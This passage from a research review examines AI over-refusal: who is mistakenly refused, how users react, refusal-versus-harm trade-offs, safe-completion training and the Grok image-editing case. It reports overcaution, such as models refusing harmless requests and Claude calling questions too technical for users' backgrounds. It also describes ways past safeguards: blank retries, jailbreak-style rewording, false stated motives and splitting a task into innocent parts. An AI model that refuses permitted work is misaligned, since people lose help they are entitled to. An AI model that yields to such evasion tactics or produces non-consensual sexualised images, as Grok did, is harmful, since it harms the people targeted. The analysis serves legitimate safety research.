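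| Less educated, non-native speaker | Quiz questions | GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The table suggests that particular models mistakenly refuse particular groups, a pattern that may disappear in the next version or in another language. It doesn't support a general rule that models refuse lawyers or less educated people. The biographies were also mostly artificial. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may exaggerate stereotypes, and few people describe themselves before asking a science question. Still, in some refusals Claude told users that a question seemed too technical for someone of their background, which a filter for dangerous content can't explain.

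Identity may matter less in newer models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. The choice of model and task mattered much more than the persona, though some differences remained. For example, there were more refusals for Black and transgender personas than for Christian ones. However, these prompts ask a model to answer as a certain person, which isn't the same as such a person asking it for help. The same caution applies to *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), in which one small Llama model refused to play some simulated respondents in a survey about abortion much more often than others. No other model in that study refused at all.

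For biologists, the choice of provider can affect refusals more than anything they say about themselves. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. The requests in a set described the same kind of task, but one involved a harmless human protein, another a protein from a risky pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Across 19 leading models, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. In these tests, which were run before Fable 5 came out, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, so they probably came from a filter around the model rather than the model itself.

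Describing the work differently helped with some providers but not others. In a smaller test on five models, Weidener and colleagues varied the standing instruction telling the model what sort of assistant it was. This changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 7 percentage points and the other models' rates by 27 to 87 points. Rewording that instruction might therefore be enough for a researcher refused by another company's model, but one refused by Anthropic's would have to switch providers or wait for Anthropic to loosen its restrictions.

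Some users get a poor answer without any refusal. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused nearly half of a set of harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and they gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), invented users who described themselves as experts got fewer facts about quitting smoking than self-described novices did, though the users also differed in occupation and smoking history. Loosening a filter would do little for either group, because filters don't cause these poor answers.

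### What people do after a refusal

How much someone gains from looser restrictions depends partly on what they lost by being refused. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight short exchanges with chatbots, 3,840 in all. The questions sounded neutral, and the researchers assigned each one a motive. A participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone looking for material to offend a particular group. The chatbot then answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a safer topic, or gave a partial answer with only general information and nothing directly usable.

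Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference to their ratings, which depended mainly on whether the answer matched what they had expected. People liked full answers best and flat refusals least, whether their motive was benign or malicious. Partial answers reduced how helpful and satisfying people found the exchange by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The one difference between the groups was that refusals annoyed participants with malicious motives more than those with benign ones.

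The participants were all role-playing, so nobody needed the jokes, and the researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in character. The ratings also measure how people felt, which can be quite different from what they could do afterwards. A vague answer about a drug might satisfy both a nurse and a poisoner without telling either of them the dose. If a company replaces refusals with partial answers, as OpenAI's training method encourages, complaints may fall sharply even though nobody has gained much.

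Zheng and colleagues also gave the questions and motives to nine models, which often complied when the stated motive was benign and held back when it was malicious. That seems to contradict the finding that claims of permission backfire, but claiming to be a humorist writing a coffee-table book is a much less familiar jailbreak than claiming to be authorised. On ordinary topics, an attacker with little skill may therefore be able to get an answer simply by lying about their motive.

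Real conversations provide better evidence on behaviour. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs in which the same model, more or less by chance, refused one user's request and answered a nearly identical request from another. Comparing what these users did next is close to an experiment. Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user pool. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

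One of those six pools consisted of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, and many of its users kept trying after a refusal. Of their next messages, 41% were blank, which prompted the model to respond again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the messages with any text, 78% repeated or escalated the request, and 17% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 5% after the model had answered.

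Refusals, then, probably put off casual users but only delay determined ones. If so, loosening restrictions helps the people who used to give up more than those who kept trying, since the latter often got their answers anyway. This would favour harmless users if attackers are more persistent than average. That is plausible, but Kireyev's data can't confirm it, and a novelist may retry as persistently as a criminal. The logs also come from older models on research websites, whose users like to test limits.

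### Prompts are not people

Benchmarks such as XSTest and FalseReject give every prompt the same weight. Röttger and colleagues point out that their questions aren't equally realistic. People do ask how to kill a Python process, but few need James Bond's social security number. If a new model starts answering both, each adds the same amount to its score, although the first change might help thousands of programmers and the second almost nobody.

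A mistaken refusal can also affect some users more than others. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 prompts in groups of close paraphrases and found that models would accept one wording and reject another with the same meaning. A user who takes the refusal as final misses an answer that another user gets by spending a few seconds rephrasing. Existing benchmarks score each prompt separately, so they record the same false positive for both users.

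Even real requests can be misleading if a few people send many of them. The GPT-3.5 pool in Kireyev's study contained about 30,000 conversations from about 10,000 users. Refusals at first appeared to make people more likely to continue, but once Kireyev accounted for repeated conversations by the same users, the margin of error grew more than sixfold and the result was no longer statistically significant. This correction is impossible for most benchmarks because they have no users.

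Benchmark scores can't show how the benefits of loosening restrictions are distributed, because they count prompts rather than the people sending them. Suppose a model starts answering 2,000 more harmless prompts from a benchmark. In real use, the newly allowed requests might come from 100,000 patients asking one question each, or mostly from a few hundred people who repeatedly try to get past the filter. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

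## Does refusing less always mean helping attackers more?

Benchmarks that include both harmful and harmless prompts can show whether models that refuse less also help attackers more. Two large comparisons of this kind seem to contradict each other. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no relationship between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Every loosening would help attackers if the first result held everywhere, whereas companies could cut mistaken refusals without worrying about misuse if the second did.

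### Why the two studies disagree

To build their benchmark, Cui and colleagues had a model with few restrictions write harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and rewrite each one into five that sounded harmful but weren't. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe, which left 80,000 harmless prompts. The main comparison tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest harmless prompts, which several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on both.

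Even with such a high correlation, there were large exceptions.

| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large | 9.7% | 27.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo refused the same share of harmless prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answered over ten times as many harmful ones. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the three models used to classify prompts as safe, which may have made its refusal rate on harmless prompts look lower. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the three, and it refused 88% of the harmless prompts.

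Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 mostly small models that anyone can download. They measured how often each model complied with harmful prompts, so if models that refused less also helped attackers more, the correlation would be negative. On prompts from OR-Bench, the correlation was -0.032, which is practically zero.

That figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation calculated from the study's published results is about -0.40. Al Hasan and Biswas also used an ordinary correlation, which is more sensitive to outliers than the rank correlation Cui and colleagues used. A rank correlation for all 21 models is about -0.31. This suggests a modest trade-off, but 21 models are too few to be confident.

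It is still much weaker than the trade-off Cui and colleagues found, and the prompts may explain part of the difference. The 2026 study's margins of error suggest that it used the full set of harmless prompts, and all but three of its models refused fewer than 10% of them. Cui and colleagues used harder prompts, which probably widened the difference in refusal rates between strict and permissive models.

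The studies also count different things as failures. Cui and colleagues counted refusals, so a model that replied to a harmful prompt only to correct its premise could still count as having answered it. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, so they counted the same reply as safe. Their measure is closer to what attackers gain, but it is harder to apply. They had two AI judges grade every answer, and the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Errors of that size can hide a real relationship between refusing less and helping attackers more.

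Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how often a model refuses harmless prompts is largely independent of how often it complies with harmful ones. A safer conclusion is that a low refusal rate on harmless prompts is, by itself, weak evidence of how a model handles harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1 7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 30%.

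Neither study provides much evidence about skilled attackers, partly because some "harmless" prompts are ambiguous. One is a request for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered, which could come from a worried saver or from a debtor hiding money from a court. A model that starts answering it gets a better score regardless of who is asking.

### Comparing models and adjusting one

Comparisons between models may not show what will happen when a company loosens the restrictions on one service. One model may refuse less than another because it is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Loosening the cut-off within a single model normally lets through more of both.

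Over three releases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but Cui and colleagues found that later releases also answered more harmful prompts. The model seems to have become more willing to answer both kinds of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo seems better at telling them apart, because it mistakenly refused harmless prompts at the same low rate but answered far fewer harmful ones.

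Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, came close to moving a cut-off inside a single model. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with refusing in three small open models, then amplified those patterns by different amounts. Their test had 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. They chose many prompts that the unmodified model got wrong, so the percentages below aren't ordinary error rates. The table gives results for one pattern linked to safety refusals.

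| Model | Refusal strengthened | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Not at all | 44% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | Slightly | 58% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | Strongly | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Slightly | 95% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Moderately | 97% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Strongly | 100% | 99% |

Correct and mistaken refusals rose together, and the other ten patterns had broadly similar effects. They mostly changed how the model refused, for example by citing the law or saying it didn't understand.

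Reading the table from bottom to top shows what loosening would do. Going from strong to slight strengthening in Llama would newly allow 69% of the harmless prompts and 41% of the harmful ones. Removing the slight strengthening would newly allow another 5% of the harmless prompts and 14% of the harmful ones. Every step helps attackers somewhat, but only the last gives them more than their share by the formula introduced earlier. In Gemma, going from strong to moderate strengthening would newly allow 40% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the harmful ones. So it may be possible to loosen a very strict model a good deal without helping attackers much, but this may not be true of a model that is already permissive.

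The instructions a model is given can also affect who benefits when it refuses less. When Cui and colleagues told models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the figures were around 20% and 10%. Removing the instruction would therefore help harmless users more than attackers on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but do the reverse on Mistral Large.

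Retraining lets a company do more than raise or lower refusals across the board. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training it only on refusals cut unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

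They then added pairs of prompts on the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. On 1,539 new pairs, mistaken refusals fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%. The model therefore answered an additional 29% of the harmless prompts and 4% of the harmful ones, about a sevenfold difference. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since the training sets weren't perfectly matched.

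This is good evidence that refusing less doesn't have to help attackers much. It is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, because the harmful prompts came from an AI model and weren't designed to get past this particular filter. Someone who knew where the new boundary was could word a harmful request to resemble the harmless prompt in a pair.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is meant to make such wording matter less by grading the model's answer instead of relying on a guess about the user's intent.

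Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from examples of applying OpenAI's written policy for the subject and then responding in one of three ways. It learns to answer harmless requests in full, give general guidance without operational detail on restricted subjects, and decline the rest with a brief reason and some alternatives.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers. Two other models score them for safety and helpfulness, and the two scores are multiplied to give the reward. An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it serves the user's broader interests, for instance by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

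In an invented example, detailed instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give general guidance. But a mildly unsafe answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety would earn 0.45, which is also more than a refusal earns. The formula therefore strongly discourages severe failures but may tolerate some minor ones.

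OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It compared two versions of the same model that differed only in safety training. It also compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, but those two models differ in many other ways too. An AI grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe answers.

| Type of request | Same model with the new training | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
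|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | 10 points safer, more helpful |

Malicious users got the largest gain in helpfulness, but much of it could come from politer and more informative refusals, since a flat refusal scores 1 on this scale and safety advice scores 2. Someone asking how to hurt a person might now get advice on handling a conflict, which raises the score but gives an attacker little help.

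The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers. In the comparison where only the safety training differed, the new method made biology answers more helpful but no safer, so GPT-5's other improvements may explain much of its advantage over o3 in biology.

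The one setback was that, with only the safety training changed, the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from the reward formula.

Reviewers who compared the two versions mostly agreed with the AI grader. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful check on it, but OpenAI ran the study and chose the prompts.

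### Who gains from safe completions

Everyday users probably gain the most, because they often want only general guidance. Professionals may gain much less, and some lose. When asked a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, o3 supplied currents, wire lengths and battery types. GPT-5 withheld those details and offered industry standards, a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed pyrotechnician who had relied on o3's answer would be worse off with GPT-5's.

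In this case, safe completions loosened the rules for people who ask bluntly, who now get some guidance instead of a flat refusal, and tightened them for anyone who uses innocent wording, including attackers. If this pattern holds generally, safe completions reduce the advantage of being good at prompting, which most kinds of loosening increase.

Independent tests suggest models don't yet do this reliably. *OpenSafeIntent* scored 20 models on how useful their answers were, giving no credit for unsafe ones. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 0.56 out of 1, and the average was 0.42. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since there is often little useful to say in response to a malicious request. GPT-5.4 also wrote the test's prompts, which may have given it an advantage.

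In the same test, general answers to ambiguous requests were often still unsafe, because they could reveal a weak point or explain how something works. Answers were much safer when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail. For example, a homeowner who asks how burglars defeat a certain lock could get specific advice on choosing a better one instead of an overview of burglary.

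Models were also less consistently safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot something than when asked for a plan. This could favor expert attackers, because a novice may need the whole plan, while an expert stuck on one step may need only an explanation. General answers that look harmless could therefore help experts more than they appear to.

Partial answers may be rarer when requests include pictures. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models on combined images and text and found that few produced safe completions at all. The GPT-5 family did best, averaging 7.9%.

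### Judging the content of a cyber request

The security company Irregular and its co-authors take a different approach, designed for cybersecurity. Their framework, set out by Linder and colleagues, ignores what users say about themselves and rates what they ask the model to do, because a request can't reliably reveal its sender's intent and an attacker can claim any purpose. In the earlier example, a different opening changed three models' responses to an identical task.

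Experts rate each request on five factors. The table applies them to one of the framework's examples, in which a user asks a model to review a DNS configuration file and suggest a more secure version. DNS is the system that connects website names to the right computers, and the changes would make it harder to impersonate the user's website or email.

| Factor | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
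| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Practitioner, with roughly 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Quite uncommon |

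A company has to set a policy for deciding, based on the ratings, whether to answer. Linder and colleagues give three examples. The strictest is based only on risk and defensive benefit, and it rules out the DNS review because the risk is above low. The other two allow the review because they can also take into account that the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack.

In a second example, a user asks a model to stop a monitoring system from raising alarms about traffic to certain addresses. Only the most permissive policy allows this request. It might be routine maintenance, but an intruder stealing data would want the same thing. The request gets the same ratings as the DNS review for risk, complexity and frequency, but it contributes slightly more to an attack and has less defensive benefit.

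Moving from the strictest policy to the middle one would therefore help the administrator with the DNS file and do almost nothing for attackers. Moving from there to the most permissive policy would allow a request that intruders have good reason to make. These two examples show how a company could predict who benefits before it changes a rule, but not how common each kind of request is.

Ignoring stated intent should help honest defenders whose explanations now count against them, as happened to the students in the cyber defence competition. It should also stop attackers from benefiting from invented excuses. But a penetration tester who really has permission can't benefit from saying so. For such users, Linder and colleagues suggest verifying identity and giving wider access to those who pass.

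Technical complexity is the hardest factor to interpret. A sophisticated answer gives an attacker expertise that would otherwise take years to gain, but it does the same for a small organisation that can't afford an expert. Refusing every complex request would hold back both, while the most skilled attackers could often manage without the model.

The framework is still a proposal based on expert judgement. People have to rate the requests by hand, and experienced professionals sometimes disagree about how to rate them. Linder and colleagues haven't tested a model trained to follow the framework, so there are no figures for how many more harmless and malicious requests it would allow.

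### Splitting a task into innocent parts

Safe completions score one answer at a time, and the cyber framework rates one request at a time, so both are vulnerable to someone who splits a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. Each answer may be safe by itself while the answers together supply much of what an attack needs.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and point to GTG-1002, a largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* calls safeguards on individual requests "necessary but not sufficient". Yuan and colleagues also graded each answer separately in their tests, so their results can't show how well safe completions work when an attacker splits a task across several requests.

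Dividing a task takes a different skill from disguising a request. The user has to know what the parts are and how to combine the answers, which an expert in the harmful field is likely to know and an unskilled offender is not. Judging content more accurately may therefore be better at stopping people whose only skill is prompting than at stopping experts. Experts also tend to have the best alternatives to the model, so they may still gain only a modest amount from it.

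Companies can respond by looking for patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. Linder and colleagues expect this to catch more tasks that have been split across requests, though not all of them. It could also flag some honest professionals, since a security team that spends a week testing its own network will send many of the same requests as someone preparing to break into it.

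## When companies relaxed their written rules, who used the new freedom?

When companies change their rules, predictions about who benefits can be checked against real use. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have relaxed written rules on military work, political writing, sensitive topics and images, but they have published almost nothing about who used the new freedom. Outsiders have counted use closely in one case, the photo editing that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot Grok in December 2025. Most people who used it seem to have had no special skill, and about half of the images they made were sexualised, mostly of women.

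### Changes to the written rules

| Change | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | No weapons development and no "military and warfare" use | No harming people, for example by developing or using weapons | Clearer wording, and room for some national security work |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | No content unsuitable for a workplace | Erotica and gore allowed in contexts such as fiction or history, and more open discussion of controversial topics | Intellectual freedom |
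| OpenAI's image rules, March 2025 | Broad refusals, including for many images of public figures | Public figures allowed unless they opt out, and hateful symbols allowed in educational contexts | Blanket refusals blocked harmless uses |
| Anthropic's usage policy, September 2025 | No campaign or lobbying content | Political content allowed unless it deceives people, disrupts elections or targets voters | The old ban hindered research, teaching and writing |
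| OpenAI's plan for adult content, October 2025 | Erotica only in contexts such as fiction | Erotica for verified adults | Treating adults like adults |

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed its ban on military use two days earlier without announcing it. A company spokesperson said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons or injure people, but that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security projects. OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and told Army Technology that it hadn't been clear whether the old policy allowed this work.

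OpenAI's old ban may not have stopped much military use. The Intercept looked at custom chatbots built on ChatGPT and found signs that US military staff were already using them for paperwork. A year earlier, OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban. If ChatGPT was already answering these requests, deleting the ban let military staff do little that they couldn't do before.

The change removed an obstacle for institutions that read the terms before signing a contract, but criminals willing to break the policy gained nothing from it. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could open up the lucrative defence market, since armed forces have plenty of data to interpret and code to write. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

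Some critics would count the Pentagon as a potential source of harm. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety expert at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since developing weapons is often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, argued that a company can't separate weapons from the command systems around them. On that view, the change gave more freedom to one of the world's most skilled users. Counting requests can't settle this dispute, because it is about which uses are legitimate.

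The next three changes in the table were mainly attempts to reduce false positives. The February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, was aimed at people who wanted to discuss a controversial subject or write a violent scene. OpenAI hasn't published how many of them benefited or how many people used the same freedom to get something harmful.

The change to the image rules came with a new image generator. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that over 130 million people had made more than 700 million images in roughly the first week. But those figures mostly measure enthusiasm for the new tool. Many of the images were family photos redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and making them didn't require looser rules about politicians or hateful symbols.

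Anthropic's update let people use Claude for ordinary political writing, but made the cyber rules more explicit by listing forbidden activities such as creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities without permission. A civics teacher could now get help with a mock campaign speech without breaking the policy. A professional propagandist probably gained less, because someone prepared to ignore the rules could already have called the speech a writing exercise. This is a guess, since Anthropic hasn't reported who used the new permission.

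### The adult mode that never launched

OpenAI's plan for adult content was different because many customers wanted this content and the company had deliberately withheld it. OpenAI intended to launch it in December 2025, once it could tell adults from children. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how OpenAI's chief executive defended the plan after a public backlash.

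OpenAI delayed the launch of an erotic version of ChatGPT twice and then shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from all three groups. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026) links the investors' concerns to the scandal over Grok's images, which had begun about three months earlier.

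OpenAI's plan for an adult content option in ChatGPT still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). By then the company had tightened its rules for younger users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version for everyone OpenAI judges to be under 18, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings.

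Nobody used the freedom that adult mode was meant to give, so it provides no evidence about who would have benefited. The main worries were also teenagers passing as adults and users becoming too attached, rather than attackers.

### Fixing mistakes and finding customers

These motives overlap, since a company that refuses fewer harmless requests also keeps more customers. The military and adult-content changes look mainly like attempts to reach new customers, and the others like attempts to fix mistakes. Of the 2026 changes, the retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier is clearly one of the fixes.

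The difference affects how well a company can predict who will benefit. When it is fixing a mistake, it can study the requests it already blocks and estimate how many are harmless. A change that attracts new customers also attracts requests that nobody was sending before, so past refusals are a poor guide. Adult mode, for example, would have changed who used ChatGPT and what they asked for.

### What changelogs leave out

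A company's changelog, its published list of changes, usually gives the new wording and a reason. It rarely shows when the company changed its filters, which may happen weeks before or after the policy change, or never. It also omits how many requests the company blocked under the old rule, how many of those it now answers, and how many accounts sent them.

Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a change had any effect, what share of newly allowed requests is malicious, or which malicious requests come from skilled attackers and which from unskilled offenders. A company could fix most of this by publishing the number of newly allowed requests in each category and the results of checking a random sample of the accounts behind them.

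Companies have little reason to disclose who used the new freedom, and some resist outside research. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, report that the social network X, which xAI owns, refused their request for data on Grok in late 2025, although European law lets researchers request such data. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, accuses X of blocking research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualized-image abuse. Outsiders could still count what people did with Grok because it posted its answers publicly.

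### Image editing on Grok

In December 2025 xAI added photo editing to Grok on X. A user could tag Grok in a reply to a stranger's photo and ask it to change the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues explain that making such an image used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, getting a photo of the target, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else. Grok combined these steps into a single public reply.

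xAI added a new feature with weak safeguards rather than relaxing a rule it had been enforcing, so this wasn't strictly a loosening. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the missing safeguards were a choice, and cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The case still shows what a large population asks for when a service will answer almost anything.

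Image generation with Grok rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

Several outsiders tried to estimate how many of the images were sexualised. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) analysed a sample for the research group AI Forensics. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a day's output for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues made their own estimate for the New York Times and reported another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse.

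| Who counted | Sample | Result | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire | None given |
| Oh | Images posted over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
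| CCDH | 20,000 random images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 3 million out of 4.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, allowing for their different definitions. Oh's rate is about 160,000 images a day, the New York Times estimate is 200,000 and CCDH's is about 270,000. The New York Times counted only images of women. It used one AI model to find them and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH counted images of people of any age or sex and included swimwear, so some of its three million images may have been fairly tame.

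CCDH's estimate for children is much less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* says these images likely showed children, so judgements about age add further uncertainty. Bouchaud's sample was the same size but from a slightly earlier period, and a manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire.

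These totals don't separate abusive images from consensual ones. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis noted that CCDH hadn't said how many of the images lacked the subject's consent. Some people edited pictures of themselves, and Musk clearly consented to the image of himself in a bikini. But Fontana and colleagues' later study suggests that such cases were a small minority. Users presented themselves as the person shown in only 57 of 1,526 successful requests for intimate images.

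### Who asked for the images

Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 accounts, an average of between two and three each. Misuse on this scale involved many users, although the sample doesn't show how many sexualised images each account requested. Most of the accounts probably belonged to men. Software classified 83% of the image requesters with a face in their profile picture as male, and first names gave almost the same figure. But only about three in ten accounts had a usable picture or name, so the rest could be different.

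Users didn't have to know how to edit a photo or invent a cover story. Common words in their requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, and other users replied asking Grok for sexualised versions.

Most victims weren't famous either. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images, although the model that identified them could easily have missed minor celebrities. Unskilled users probably gained a lot from being able to target a classmate or colleague, because nobody else was likely to have made such a picture for them.

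Not everyone who used the feature did harm. Nearly half of Bouchaud's images didn't show anyone in minimal attire, and footballers such as Lionel Messi were among the public figures who appeared most often. The harmless users got a free and entertaining photo editor. But the harmful share was far larger than in the earlier invented example, where malicious requests made up 1.5% of those newly allowed. Even if only half of the sexualised images in the New York Times estimate were abusive, they would still be a fifth of everything Grok posted. Malicious users are often a tiny minority, but that seems to be far from true when the harmful act is easy, amusing to the person doing it and apparently free of consequences.

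The case also weakens the argument that a restriction is pointless if people can get the same thing elsewhere. Apps for undressing people in photos existed long before Grok could do it. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more sexualised images than that in a single day, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because videos take more work than images. Most Grok users had evidently not been making such images in these numbers with other tools. A company that assumed they had would have greatly underestimated the marginal risk of Grok's feature.

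Musk's posts and the trend they started also drove the surge, so weak restrictions were not its only cause. The public setting probably mattered too, because it gave users an audience and let them humiliate their targets directly. The same editing tool in a private app might have attracted far fewer people.

### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X promised to block new images of this kind in countries where they are illegal.

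The new restrictions had a quick effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's own app and website still produced far more explicit pictures. Some users may have moved there, where nobody outside xAI could count what they made. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

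Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies and collected about two million conversations, including 50,041 with an image they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as successful requests for sexualised images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041.

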